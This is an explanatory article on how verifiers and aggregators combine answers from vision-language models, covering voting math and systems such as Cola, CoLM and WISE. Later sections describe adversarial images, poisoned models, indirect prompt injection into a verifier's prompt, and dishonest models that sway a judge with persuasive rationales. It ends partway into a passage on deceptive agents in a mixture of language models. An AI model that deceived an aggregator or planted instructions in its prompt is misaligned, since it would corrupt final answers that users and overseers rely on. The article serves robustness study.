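# Robustness of language-model verifiers and aggregators over vision-language model outputs

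## What do verifiers and aggregators do with the output of vision-language models?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text. Many systems ask several VLMs the same question about an image, or ask one VLM several times, and then have another model read the replies and make the final decision. A model that scores, accepts, rejects or chooses among the replies is a verifier, which many papers call a judge. An aggregator turns several replies into one final answer, and it can be a model or a rule such as a majority vote. The two roles overlap, since a verifier that picks one of three replies has also aggregated them.

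According to *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025), a VLM usually has a vision encoder that turns the image into numerical features and a connector that maps those features into the space that a large language model (LLM) uses for words. The LLM then produces text from the question and the mapped features, which it processes roughly as if they were extra words.

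The simplest task for a VLM is captioning, which means writing a short description of an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task of visual question answering (VQA), in which a model receives an image and a question in ordinary language and must return an accurate answer in ordinary language. The question may concern a background detail that a general caption would leave out. Answers are often a few words long or chosen from a fixed list, so a program can mark them. According to the survey *Visual question answering* (2025), since 2019 researchers have developed models that train on large collections of images and text and can do both captioning and VQA.

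A VLM can also return a rationale, the explanation it gives for its answer. *Watch Wider and Think Deeper* (2026) describes step-by-step rationales, which break a question into parts and tie each part to something visible in the image. But a rationale is also generated text, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right.

### One question, three candidates

Take an invented photograph of a street. A white van stands at the kerb beside a sign that permits loading until ten in the morning. A clock over a bakery shows twenty past ten. The question is "May the van load here now?" and the right answer is no. Three VLMs reply:

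| VLM | Answer | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | The sign forbids all stopping. |
| B | Yes | The sign permits loading until ten, and the clock shows twenty to ten. |
| C | No | The sign permits loading until ten, and the clock shows twenty past ten. |

Each row is a candidate, which consists of a proposed answer and its caption or rationale. Candidate A gives the right answer for a bad reason. Candidate B reads the sign correctly but misreads the clock, and its "yes" follows from what it reports. A majority vote over the answers returns "no" without using the rationales. A language model that receives the whole table can also use the rationales, but it can go wrong in more ways.

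### Scoring, choosing and merging

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), a benchmark that compares multimodal models' verdicts with people's, uses three settings: scoring a response, comparing a pair, and ranking a batch. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines them formally. Given a question $q$, an image $v$ and a candidate response $r$, a scoring verifier returns a number $s$ between 1 and 5. In a pairwise comparison, it receives two candidates, $r_a$ and $r_b$, and returns $r_a \succ r_b$, $r_b \succ r_a$ or, in some versions, a tie. In a ranking, it orders $K$ candidates.

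With scoring, the verifier rates each candidate separately. It might give A a 2 and both B and C a 4. The system then needs a rule for choosing, such as taking the highest score or accepting anything above 3, and a way to break ties. But scoring also lets the system reject every candidate and decline to answer.

A model can give a score without writing down a number. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that use the probability of the word "Yes" in reply to a single question, judges that combine the results of many small questions, and judges that write out a rating. These judges score images (whether a picture matches a description, or whether it is safe to publish) rather than answers about images, so the findings need some care when applied to VQA.

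A verifier that chooses receives all the candidate answers together and returns one unchanged. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two VLMs that disagree about an image exchange arguments, and a language model picks the winner. A verifier of this kind cannot return a right answer when every candidate is wrong, so it helps to know a system's coverage, the share of questions on which at least one candidate is right.

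A merging aggregator does not have that limit because it writes a new answer. In *CoLM* (2025), several "client" VLMs answer the same query independently and a central model writes the final response. For the van, a good merged answer would be "No, loading ended at ten and it is now twenty past." But the central model could also write "No, the sign forbids all stopping after ten", which combines A's error with C's reading. None of the VLMs reported that, and the photograph does not support it.

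The candidates can also come from a single VLM. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) give one VLM the original image and several altered copies (cropped, blurred, partly masked), and an LLM then writes one caption from the details that recur. *PDA* (2026) uses an LLM to turn the answers to several sub-questions into one short reply. For captions, the LLM either keeps the original caption or corrects it as little as possible, which falls somewhere between choosing and merging.

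### With or without the image

The answer in the van example depends on the clock. A text-only verifier receives only the question and the candidates. It can detect that B and C agree about the sign and that A reads it differently, and it can check that each answer follows from its rationale, but it cannot check the time. An image-reading verifier also receives the photograph and can read the clock itself, though it may misread it as B did.

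*Latent-Lens* (2026) includes a nearly minimal text-only setup. A language model receives a prompt containing a statement that a vision model has looked at the image, the vision model's response, and a request for a short answer based on that response. Adhikari and Lapata's "blind" judge receives more: the question, a description of the image from each of the two VLMs, and the transcript of their arguments.

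One reason to withhold the image is cost. Kadvil and colleagues use a small VLM to write captions and call a larger LLM only when earlier checks flag an image as suspicious. They also argue that reconciling conflicting descriptions takes more reasoning than producing them, so the stronger model belongs at the end of the pipeline, where it doesn't need vision. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) also divides the work between a VLM that writes captions suited to the question and a separate reasoner that works from them.

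Many commercial models are accessed through an interface that hides their weights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), who built a system called Cola, point out in *Large Language Models are Visual Reasoning Coordinators* that older ways of combining models, by averaging their weights or predictions, are cumbersome to apply to such models, whereas a language model can read whatever text they return.

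Adhikari and Lapata instead study whether a weaker model can supervise stronger ones. They use a text-only judge because it lacks the expertise of the VLMs it supervises.

The argument for giving the verifier the image is that some disputes cannot be resolved without it. However, any fault in the image then reaches the verifier directly, as well as through the candidates.

### Where interference can enter

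Someone who wants the system to answer "yes" about the van could alter the photograph before any model receives it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this an evasion attack, in which the attacker modifies an input to a trained model so that it stays close to the original but changes the output. A picture modified this way is called an adversarial image. All three VLMs receive the same photograph, so a single alteration can cause a shared error, in which they all give the same wrong answer.

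Ye and colleagues explain that images are a weak spot because they are continuous and high-dimensional, which leaves far more room for small changes than the discrete units of text do. The changes can also be visible, as in NIST's example of stickers on a road sign that cause a classifier to misread it.

Kadvil and colleagues distinguish misleading attacks, which are meant to elicit a false but harmless-looking answer, from jailbreaks, which are meant to elicit prohibited content. An attack on the van question is a misleading attack, so a filter for harmful content would not catch it.

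An attacker can also control the text from one VLM, such as B, while the photograph stays intact. B's operator may want a false answer, or someone may have tampered with B's parameters earlier (NIST classifies such tampering as model poisoning). B can then return "yes" with any rationale that seems likely to persuade. A and C still work normally, so the damage depends on how much one candidate can sway the final decision.

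The attacker could instead attack the verifier's input. The verifier's prompt contains instructions and the candidates in some order, often with labels that identify which model wrote each one. Someone who can write into that prompt might reorder the candidates, swap the labels, or add a sentence disguised as an instruction. The final answer can then be wrong even if all three VLMs are right. NIST lists a related threat to generative models, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads while doing its task. If the verifier reads images, its input also includes the photograph. Wang and colleagues study an attacker who knows the judge's instructions and wants a higher score, but can change only the image.

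The verifier sometimes cannot tell these cases apart. The sentence "The clock shows twenty to ten" is the same whether an altered photograph misled an honest VLM, a dishonest VLM invented the time, or B misread the clock.

### What the attacker knows and can change

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker wants one particular wrong output in a targeted attack and any wrong output in an untargeted attack. These goals are the same for a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer, but differ for a question like "What time does the clock show?", which has many.

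A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture, parameters and gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input). A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between these two.

An attacker without inside access to a model can prepare an adversarial image on a substitute model and then use it against the real target. If the attack succeeds, it is said to transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker never queries the target, keeps the change to the image within a fixed bound, and may replace only one token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

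NIST treats transfer as a black-box attack made under restricted access, while Wang and colleagues call it gray-box. It is safer to describe attacks by what the attacker has access to, especially in a pipeline, where access can differ between components. An attacker might have downloaded A, have paid access to B, and know nothing about the verifier. That attack is white-box against A but much weaker against the system as a whole. NIST's definition of white-box also includes adaptive attacks, which account for the defences in place. For an aggregator, that means the attacker knows which other VLMs take part and how the system combines their answers.

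What the attacker can change in an image usually comes with a number, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. If $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds to the image, the limit is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which means that no single pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues use $\epsilon = 8/255$. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a red value of 120 may then end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget limits the largest change and not the total, so every pixel in the photograph may move at once. It has no bearing on a sticker, and none on a dishonest VLM, which can write whatever it likes.

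### Clean and attacked accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly when nobody has interfered. Attacked accuracy is the same share, on the same questions, under a stated attack. If $F$ is the whole pipeline, $y_i$ the right answer to question $i$, and $x_i$ and $x_i'$ the pipeline's inputs before and after the interference, then

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[F(x_i) = y_i], \qquad A_{\text{attacked}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[F(x_i') = y_i].$$

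Suppose a pipeline answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean inputs. Under attack, 32 of those 80 answers become wrong and 2 of the other 20 happen to become right, so accuracy falls by 30 points to 50%. Papers often report an attack success rate instead. If that rate counts only the questions the pipeline originally got right, it is 32 out of 80, or 40%, for the same attack.

The same calculations work for a single VLM, but the results can differ a lot from those for the pipeline. An attack that ruins A's output may not change the final answer if B and C outweigh it. An attack on the verifier's prompt can ruin the final answer without affecting A's output. Captions need a different measure because two correct captions rarely match word for word. Kadvil and colleagues measure how close a caption is in meaning to a reference caption.

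### Errors without an attacker

A verifier can also go wrong without anyone interfering. If it tends to favour whichever candidate comes first, and the system happens to list B first, the answer about the van may be "yes" only because of the order. *Judge Anything* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal judges, runs its pairwise comparisons with the positions switched to reduce this position bias.

Persuasive writing can have a similar effect. Adhikari and Lapata define a VLM's win rate as the share of disagreements in which the judge's answer matches that VLM's answer. They call a VLM "deceptive" if it convinces the judge more often than it answers correctly. Although the word suggests intent, the definition doesn't require it, so a VLM that writes fluent rationales for unintentional mistakes would count as deceptive.

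An input is an attack if somebody chose it in order to change the output. An ordinary bias already lowers clean accuracy, so it may hardly affect the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, and a pipeline with severe position bias can look robust by that measure. An attacker who knows about the bias and controls the order of the candidates can also exploit it by putting B first.

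## How does the way answers are combined change the final answer?

The method used to combine answers determines which features of the candidates can affect the final answer, such as the answers themselves, the rationales, the models' names, or each model's confidence. For example, the order of the candidates can change what a language model writes after reading them, but not the result of a majority vote, which only counts answers.

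### Five rules and one set of candidates

Suppose $n$ VLMs answer a question $q$ about the same image. VLM $i$ gives an answer $a_i$ with a rationale $z_i$, and $\hat a$ is the final answer. A majority vote returns the most common answer:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

The bracket is 1 if VLM $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. This is a plurality vote, since with more than two options the winner may have less than half of the votes, but most papers call it majority voting.

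Averaging needs more from each VLM. Instead of one answer, VLM $i$ supplies a score $P_i(a)$ for every possible answer, and the system takes the answer with the highest mean:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(a).$$

A weighted vote uses a verifier. The verifier gives each candidate a score $f(q, z_i, a_i)$, and each answer collects the scores of the candidates that support it:

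$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\; f(q, z_i, a_i).$$

If the system skips the sum and simply takes the candidate with the highest score, the verifier decides alone.

A language model that chooses returns the number of one candidate, so that $\hat a = a_j$ with

$$j = \mathrm{LM}\big(q, (a_1, z_1), \dots, (a_n, z_n)\big) \in \{1, \dots, n\}.$$

Merging uses the same input, but the language model's output is itself the final answer, $\hat a = \mathrm{LM}(q, (a_1, z_1), \dots, (a_n, z_n))$. In both cases, the language model applies an internal rule that nobody can write down as arithmetic.

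These rules can disagree a lot. In the street photograph, the sign permits loading until ten and the clock shows twenty past ten. Suppose the question is now "How many minutes ago did the loading period end?", with the options 0 (it has not ended), 20 and 80. The right answer is 20. Four VLMs reply, and all the numbers are invented:

| VLM | Answer | Sign permits loading until | Clock shows | Scores for 0 / 20 / 80 | Verifier's score |
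|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ten | 9:40 | 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | eleven | 10:20 | 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 20 | ten | 10:20 | 0.1 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80 | nine | 10:20 | 0.1 / 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.4 |

The majority vote returns 0, which has two of the four votes. Averaging the models' probabilities gives 0.30 for 0, 0.25 for 20 and 0.45 for 80, so it returns 80. The average favors 80 because VLM 4 is nearly certain of it and the other three models all rank it second.

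In the weighted vote, the answer 20 scores 0.6, 0 scores 0.5 and 80 scores 0.4, so the vote returns the right answer, 20. But if the verifier had given VLM 2 a score of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the answer 0 would have won by 0.7 to 0.6, even though VLM 3 would still have had the highest single score.

A language model that picks one of the answers might compare the clock and sign readings separately. Three VLMs read the clock as 10:20, two read the sign as ten, and only VLM 3 reports both, so the model might pick VLM 3. It might also pick VLM 4 because VLM 4's answer is well written. A model that merges the answers could write "20 minutes if the limit is ten o'clock, 80 if it is nine". That describes the disagreement fairly, but it doesn't match any of the options, so a program would probably mark it wrong.

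Without VLM 3, no candidate is right, so neither kind of vote can return 20, and neither can a model that only chooses among the candidates. Averaging can sometimes return the right answer in such cases, because an answer that no VLM ranks first may still have the highest mean. To return 20, a merging model would have to combine VLM 1's reading of the sign with VLM 2's reading of the clock, and nothing in the text shows that those are the right two readings.

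### When does voting help?

Take a yes/no question and five models that are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are right. If the models are independent, the probability is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

If five models make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when the models are weak. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time.

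Models err independently if one model being wrong doesn't change the probability that the others are wrong. If five copies of a model that is right 70% of the time always agree, their vote is also right 70% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't help. Independence can also fail among unrelated models. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each model is still right 70% of the time overall, and the models err independently within each half. But a majority vote of five is right on 99.9% of the easy questions and 40.7% of the hard ones, which averages to 70.3%, barely better than a single model.

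When several vision-language models look at the same photograph, a blurred clock can lead them to make the same error, just as an adversarial image can.

Chen and colleagues tested majority voting on the multiple-choice form of A-OKVQA, a set of about 25,000 questions that need common sense or outside knowledge as well as the picture. Three runs of the same small VLM, OFA-base, scored 45.8%, 46.1% and 45.7%, but their vote scored 44.8%, lower than any of them. Three different sizes of OFA scored 39.0%, 42.5% and 45.8%, and their vote scored 46.7%. So in these experiments voting helped only when the models differed in size. Even then, the gain over the best model was under one point, and models from one family probably share many errors.

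A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member when the others are much weaker. Cherian, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, tested five VLMs on SMART-840, a set of 840 multiple-choice problems from children's mathematics olympiads, most of which include an image. GPT-4.1 alone scored 60.6%, and the other four (Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Qwen-VL) scored between 37.2% and 44.3%. A majority vote of all five scored 55.6%, 5 percentage points below GPT-4.1 alone.

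Unequal weights can repair this if the reliabilities are known. Suppose that two answers are equally likely beforehand and that model $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, its vote multiplies the odds of its answer by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms, so the best rule is a weighted vote with

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

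A model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker models have a combined weight of 2.03, so the stronger model's answer should win even when all five oppose it. Nobody knows $p_i$ for the question at hand, so a system has to estimate it. The systems below differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

### Weights from a trained verifier

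The weighted vote above comes from Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. They worked on text-only problems. For each question, a language model wrote 100 solutions, and a much smaller language model, the verifier, estimated the probability that each solution led to the right answer. To train the verifier, they generated solutions to 1,000 questions per task and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right.

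On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the three rules gave these accuracies (in per cent) for the same kind of solutions:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

In the last row, the strongest model's solutions were good enough that a plain vote did well, and letting the verifier decide alone lowered the score by 14 points. This is probably because a verifier working alone has to avoid overrating even one wrong solution out of 100. In a weighted vote, an overrated solution has little effect unless other solutions reach the same wrong answer.

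The opposite happened on CLUTRR, a set of stories from which a model has to work out how two people are related. Voting over code-davinci-002's solutions scored 43.8%, while the verifier scored 95.9% with or without the vote, so nearly all of the improvement came from the verifier's training.

The formula applies equally well to VLMs, but the results may not, because a text-only verifier can check an answer's arithmetic but not its reading of a clock in a photograph.

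### Cola: a language model that reads captions and answers

Cola, the system that Chen and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the formula with a language model. It is old now, and its VLMs were small (under 500 million parameters each), but its experiments take the aggregator apart in unusual detail. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Two VLMs, called OFA and BLIP, each write a short caption of the image.
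2. Each VLM answers the question in its own words, without the list of options.
3. A program puts everything into one prompt, which explains that OFA and BLIP are two different VLMs that provide clues. The prompt then gives both captions, the question, both answers and the options, with the name "OFA" or "BLIP" in front of each caption and answer.
4. A language model (FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters in the main experiments) writes an answer, and a program matches it to the closest option.

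This falls between choosing and merging, because the final answer has to be one of the options but neither VLM needs to have proposed it. In one example, the question was why people might sit in a certain place, and the options were to testify, to rest, to shop and to get a tattoo. OFA answered "to eat" and BLIP answered "yes". Both captions mentioned colourful umbrellas, and OFA's added that they were on a riverwalk. The language model correctly chose "to rest".

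Cola has two versions. Cola-Zero uses the language model without fine-tuning, and its prompt may include a few worked examples ("two-shot" means two examples). For Cola-FT, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model for one pass over the dataset's training questions and left the two VLMs unchanged. As a baseline, they scored each option by how close in meaning it was to each VLM's reply, then averaged the scores over the two VLMs.

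On the A-OKVQA validation set the accuracies were:

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP alone | 50.8 |
| OFA alone | 54.8 |
| Averaging OFA and BLIP | 56.6 |
| Cola-Zero, no examples | 65.4 |
| Cola-Zero, two-shot | 70.4 |
| Cola-FT | 77.7 |

### How much of Cola's gain comes from combining?

Cola-FT beats averaging by 21 points, but not all of that gain comes from a better way of combining two VLMs. Fine-tuning accounts for 7.3 of those points, the gap between Cola-FT and two-shot Cola-Zero, which reads the same captions and answers.

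Leaving out one of the VLMs gives a more telling comparison. When the fine-tuned language model was given only OFA's caption and answer, it scored 74.0%, which is 19.2 points more than OFA alone. Adding BLIP raised the score by 3.8 points, to 77.7%. Starting with BLIP and adding OFA raised the score by 4.5 points. So most of Cola-FT's gain over a single VLM comes from a large language model that has world knowledge, is given the answer options and has trained on the task. The second VLM contributes perhaps a fifth. Chen and colleagues ran this test on the fine-tuned version, so it doesn't settle how Cola-Zero's gain divides.

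Cola-Zero seems to depend heavily on having a list of options. On OK-VQA, a similar dataset where the system must answer without options, averaging scored 39.2% and two-shot Cola-Zero scored 39.4%, while Cola-FT reached 62.4%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cola-Zero depends on the format of the question. In A-OKVQA, a VLM that replies "to eat" hasn't seen that "to rest" is on the list, so the language model does some of its useful work by converting loose replies into permitted ones, rather than by weighing the VLMs' answers against each other.

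Fine-tuning seems to teach the language model both a general skill of coordinating VLMs and patterns specific to the dataset. Language models fine-tuned on two other tasks (judging whether a statement fits an image, and judging spatial relations) scored 71.2% and 71.4% on A-OKVQA, compared with 65.4% for Cola-Zero without examples. These gains of about 6 points are roughly half of the 12-point gain from fine-tuning on A-OKVQA's own training questions.

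The choice of language model also affects the score. With a newer pair of VLMs, two sizes of InstructBLIP, two-shot Cola-Zero scored 63.9% with Vicuna as the language model, 69.3% with Mistral and 72.3% with FLAN-T5. The candidates and the prompt were of the same kind each time, so each score applies to the language model tested and not to merging by language models in general.

### Does the aggregator weigh evidence or trust a name?

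An aggregator that reads names next to the candidates could do well without examining anything. It could simply learn that OFA is better at one kind of question and BLIP at another. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing or corrupting parts of the fine-tuned model's input:

| What the language model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Captions and answers from both VLMs, correctly named | 77.7 |
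| Caption names swapped at random half the time, in training and evaluation | 77.3 |
| Answer names correct in training, swapped in evaluation | 76.9 |
| Answer names swapped at random half the time, in training and evaluation | 76.2 |
| OFA's caption and answer only | 74.0 |
| BLIP's caption and answer only | 73.3 |
| Both answers, no captions | 72.4 |
| Both captions, no answers | 63.8 |

Removing the VLMs' answers lowered the aggregator's score by 14 points and removing their captions lowered it by 5.3, but corrupting their names never lowered it by more than 1.6. These results support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that learning each VLM's separate abilities is important to the aggregator. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of half a point may be noise.

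The test with swapped answer names suggests that the aggregator does not rely on them. With the names swapped, the language model scored 76.9%, slightly higher than the 76.2% scored by a model that could not learn from the names. If it had learned to trust BLIP on some questions, the swap would have led it to follow OFA by mistake, and it should have scored lower than the other model.

The models' names can still decide the answer to individual questions. On a question about what type of shot a tennis player was hitting, neither caption helped. OFA answered "backhand", BLIP answered "forehand", and Cola-FT returned "forehand". With the names swapped, it returned "backhand". It made the same kind of switch on a question about kitchen appliances. The aggregator seems to use the content when that is enough to decide the answer, and the name to break ties.

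This result may not generalise far. OFA and BLIP were only four points apart on A-OKVQA, so there was little to gain from trusting one over the other, and names might matter more if one model were much stronger. If the swap changed only the names and left the texts in their usual order, the language model could also have recognised each VLM by its position or by its style, such as the tendency of BLIP's captions to repeat words.

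In Cola-Zero, where the language model had no training on these VLMs, removing the VLMs' names from the answers lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 67.6%, while removing them from the captions lowered it only to 70.0%. The model had seen only two examples, so it can't have learned much about which VLM to trust. The names may have just helped it parse the prompt.

The aggregator doesn't always use the evidence in its prompt. One question asked what kind of zone a bicycle was parked in. BLIP's caption mentioned a pedestrian crossing sign, and OFA correctly answered "pedestrian". But BLIP answered "no parking", and both versions of Cola gave the same answer, even though it conflicted with BLIP's own caption. On another question, about what some people were doing in the water, Cola-Zero replied "OFA", the name of one of the models, which is an error that a vote over the models' answers can't produce.

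### CoLM: every model reads every answer

*CoLM* (2025) uses a central model to write the final response only for text-only tasks. For images, each VLM answers the question, a program joins all the answers into one prompt, and every VLM receives that prompt and answers again. Because there is no single aggregator, four VLMs produce four final answers.

The four models were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Janus-Pro-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The weaker two improved much more than the stronger two on the average of eight benchmark scores, out of 100. LLaVA rose from 38.6 to 56.1 and Janus from 47.6 to 58.1, while Qwen rose only from 61.9 to 63.3 and GPT-4o from 63.5 to 64.5.

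A weak model can gain by copying a strong one, so it's more informative to compare the best model before the exchange with the best model after it. The best result was higher after the exchange on five of the eight scores, mostly by small margins, and lower on the other three. For example, Qwen scored 881 before the exchange on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and no model scored above 865 afterward.

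The most revealing experiment gave Janus the answers of just one other model at a time:

| What Janus read | MMBench | AI2D | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Janus alone) | 0.665 | 0.679 | 0.373 |
| LLaVA's answers | 0.597 | 0.483 | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o's answers | 0.701 | 0.742 | 0.533 |
| All the models' answers | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.460 |

MMBench tests general understanding of images, AI2D uses science diagrams and MMMU uses university-level problems. When Janus was given LLaVA's answers, it did worse on all three than it did alone. It also did worse than LLaVA alone, which scored 0.629, 0.519 and 0.273. Giving one model another's answers can therefore produce worse results than either model alone, even without any attack or dishonesty. On MMMU, Janus also did better with only GPT-4o's answers than with answers from all the models, so the extra answers reduced the benefit of GPT-4o's.

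*CoLM* doesn't report a majority vote over the same VLMs, so we can't tell how much the second reading adds beyond counting votes.

### WISE: weights from agreement

Cherian and colleagues compare rules for combining answers on the same candidates. Their system, WISE, has "solvers", which are VLMs that answer the question, and "reflectors", which check the answers and may be text-only. One model can do both jobs. In each round, every reflector scores every solver's response as 0 (wrong), 1 (unsure) or 2 (right) and explains the score. If a reflector fails to produce a usable score, −1 is recorded. A language model called the orchestrator then summarises the criticism of each response and turns it into questions for that solver, which tries again. The debate stops when all solvers agree and all reflectors accept the answer, or after eight rounds.

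The weights come from a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating how often observers make errors when nobody has the right answers. Each model $j$ has a table of probabilities $p^{j}_{\alpha\beta}$, the chance that it answers $\beta$ when the truth is $\alpha$. The method finds the tables that best explain all the answers to a batch of $\Lambda$ problems with $K$ options each:

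$$p(\text{data}) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{\Lambda}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{K}\zeta_\alpha\prod_{j=1}^{N}\prod_{\beta=1}^{K}\big(p^{j}_{\alpha\beta}\big)^{\lambda^{j}_{i\beta}}.$$

Here $\zeta_\alpha$ is the share of problems whose true answer is $\alpha$, and $\lambda^{j}_{i\beta}$ counts how often model $j$ answered $\beta$ on problem $i$. Both the true answers and the tables are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. It starts with a guess at the true answers, calculates how often each model departs from them, and revises the guess by giving more weight to the more reliable models. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. WISE adds a second set of tables for the reflectors, whose scores can also be wrong.

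The system then combines the corrected scores from all rounds in a weighted vote. In a debate of $k$ rounds, it multiplies each score from round $\ell$ by $\ell/(k(k+1))$, so later rounds count more. In a two-round debate, for example, a score of 2 adds 1/3 to an answer's total if it comes from the first round and 2/3 if it comes from the second. The system sums the weighted scores over all solvers and reflectors and returns the answer with the highest total.

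One SMART-840 problem was to find the height of the shortest of four fire-escape ladders from a drawing. No solver gave the right answer in the first round, though it appeared later. The raw scores from four rounds were still highest for a wrong answer, but correcting for each model's error rates put the right answer first.

For several debates, Cherian and colleagues kept the solvers' and reflectors' output fixed and changed only the rule (accuracies in per cent):

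| Test set and models | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Weighted vote | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-840, three models in both roles | 63.9 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| SMART-840, two solvers and three reflectors | 61.1 | 62.6 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| VisualPuzzles, three models in both roles | 57.3 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| SMART-840++, two models in both roles | 24.8 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 26.9 |

VisualPuzzles tests visual reasoning, and SMART-840++ contains new variants of SMART-840 problems. In these rows, the full WISE rule beats a majority vote by one to four points, a modest gain that is a fairly clean measure of the rule's own effect. The weighted vote without the error tables is less reliable and scores below the majority vote in the second row.

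Debate itself made little difference to accuracy on SMART-840. A majority vote over repeated answers from GPT-4.1 scored 63.2%, while a debate among GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemma 3 under an earlier method, RECONCILE, scored 62.0%. The WISE debate among the same three models scored 63.9% with a plain majority vote at the end and 68.1% with the full weighting. Debate helped more on the problems with images, where repeated answers from GPT-4.1 scored 48.6%, RECONCILE scored 50.9% and WISE scored 55.8%.

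The system's score depends heavily on the quality of its reflectors. With GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as solvers, it scored 67.7% when the same two models acted as reflectors. With three weaker models as reflectors, it scored 61.7%, barely better than GPT-4.1 alone. Reflectors can help without seeing the image. With GPT-4o as the only solver, the system scored 47.7% when GPT-4o checked its own work and 51.5% when two text-only models checked it.

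With $N$ solvers, $M$ reflectors and $K$ rounds, this approach takes at most $K(M+N+MN)$ model calls. The best SMART-840 system used three solvers and three reflectors and averaged about 30 calls per problem, compared with three for a vote among three VLMs. The error tables also require answers to many problems, so a system that handles one question at a time would have to store answers to earlier questions.

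The likelihood behind these weights is a product over models, which assumes that the models err independently given the true answer. Debate makes this assumption less accurate because the same reflectors criticise every solver, and the solvers revise their answers in response. The method also never checks answers against known correct ones, so a model's estimated reliability rises as much when it agrees with the others on a mistake as when they agree on the right answer.

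## What happens when some of the combined models are misled or dishonest?

An attacker can interfere with a vote through one dishonest model or one altered image that misleads several honest models at once. Adding honest models can help outvote the dishonest one, but it doesn't help against the altered image if they are misled too.

### One liar among five voters

Five honest VLMs that are each right 70% of the time, independently, give a majority vote that is right on 83.7% of yes/no questions. Now replace one of them with a model that always votes for the wrong answer. The majority is then right only if at least three of the four honest members are right:

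$$4 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3 + 0.7^4 = 0.412 + 0.240 = 0.652.$$

With one liar among the five members, the vote is 65.2% accurate, which is lower than the 70% accuracy of a single honest member. With two liars, the vote is right only if all three honest members are right, which happens $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$ of the time. With three liars, the vote is always wrong.

Adding honest members repairs the damage from one liar, though slowly. The vote is right 74.4% of the time with seven members, 80.6% with nine and 85.0% with eleven, so it takes six extra honest members to get back above 83.7%. In a large group, the share of liars $f$ decides the result. The right answer receives on average a share $0.7(1-f)$ of the votes, which exceeds one half only if

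$$f < 1 - \frac{1}{2 \times 0.7} = 0.286.$$

If more than 28.6% of the members are liars, enlarging the group in the same proportions makes the vote worse.

The strong assumption here is that the liar always knows the right answer. A dishonest VLM that is right 70% of the time and reports the opposite of its own answer will still report the right answer 30% of the time. With one such member among the five, the vote is right 73.1% of the time. The damage also depends on nobody knowing which member is dishonest. Under the log-odds weights from the previous section, a member that is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

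### Deceptive agents in a mixture of language models

A dishonest model can have more influence than a single vote would give it if the aggregator also reads its rationale. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measured this effect in Mixture of Agents, a text-only system that arranges seven language models in layers. Three models answer the question. Three more read the question and those answers, then write new ones. The last model, the aggregator, reads the new answers and writes the final one.

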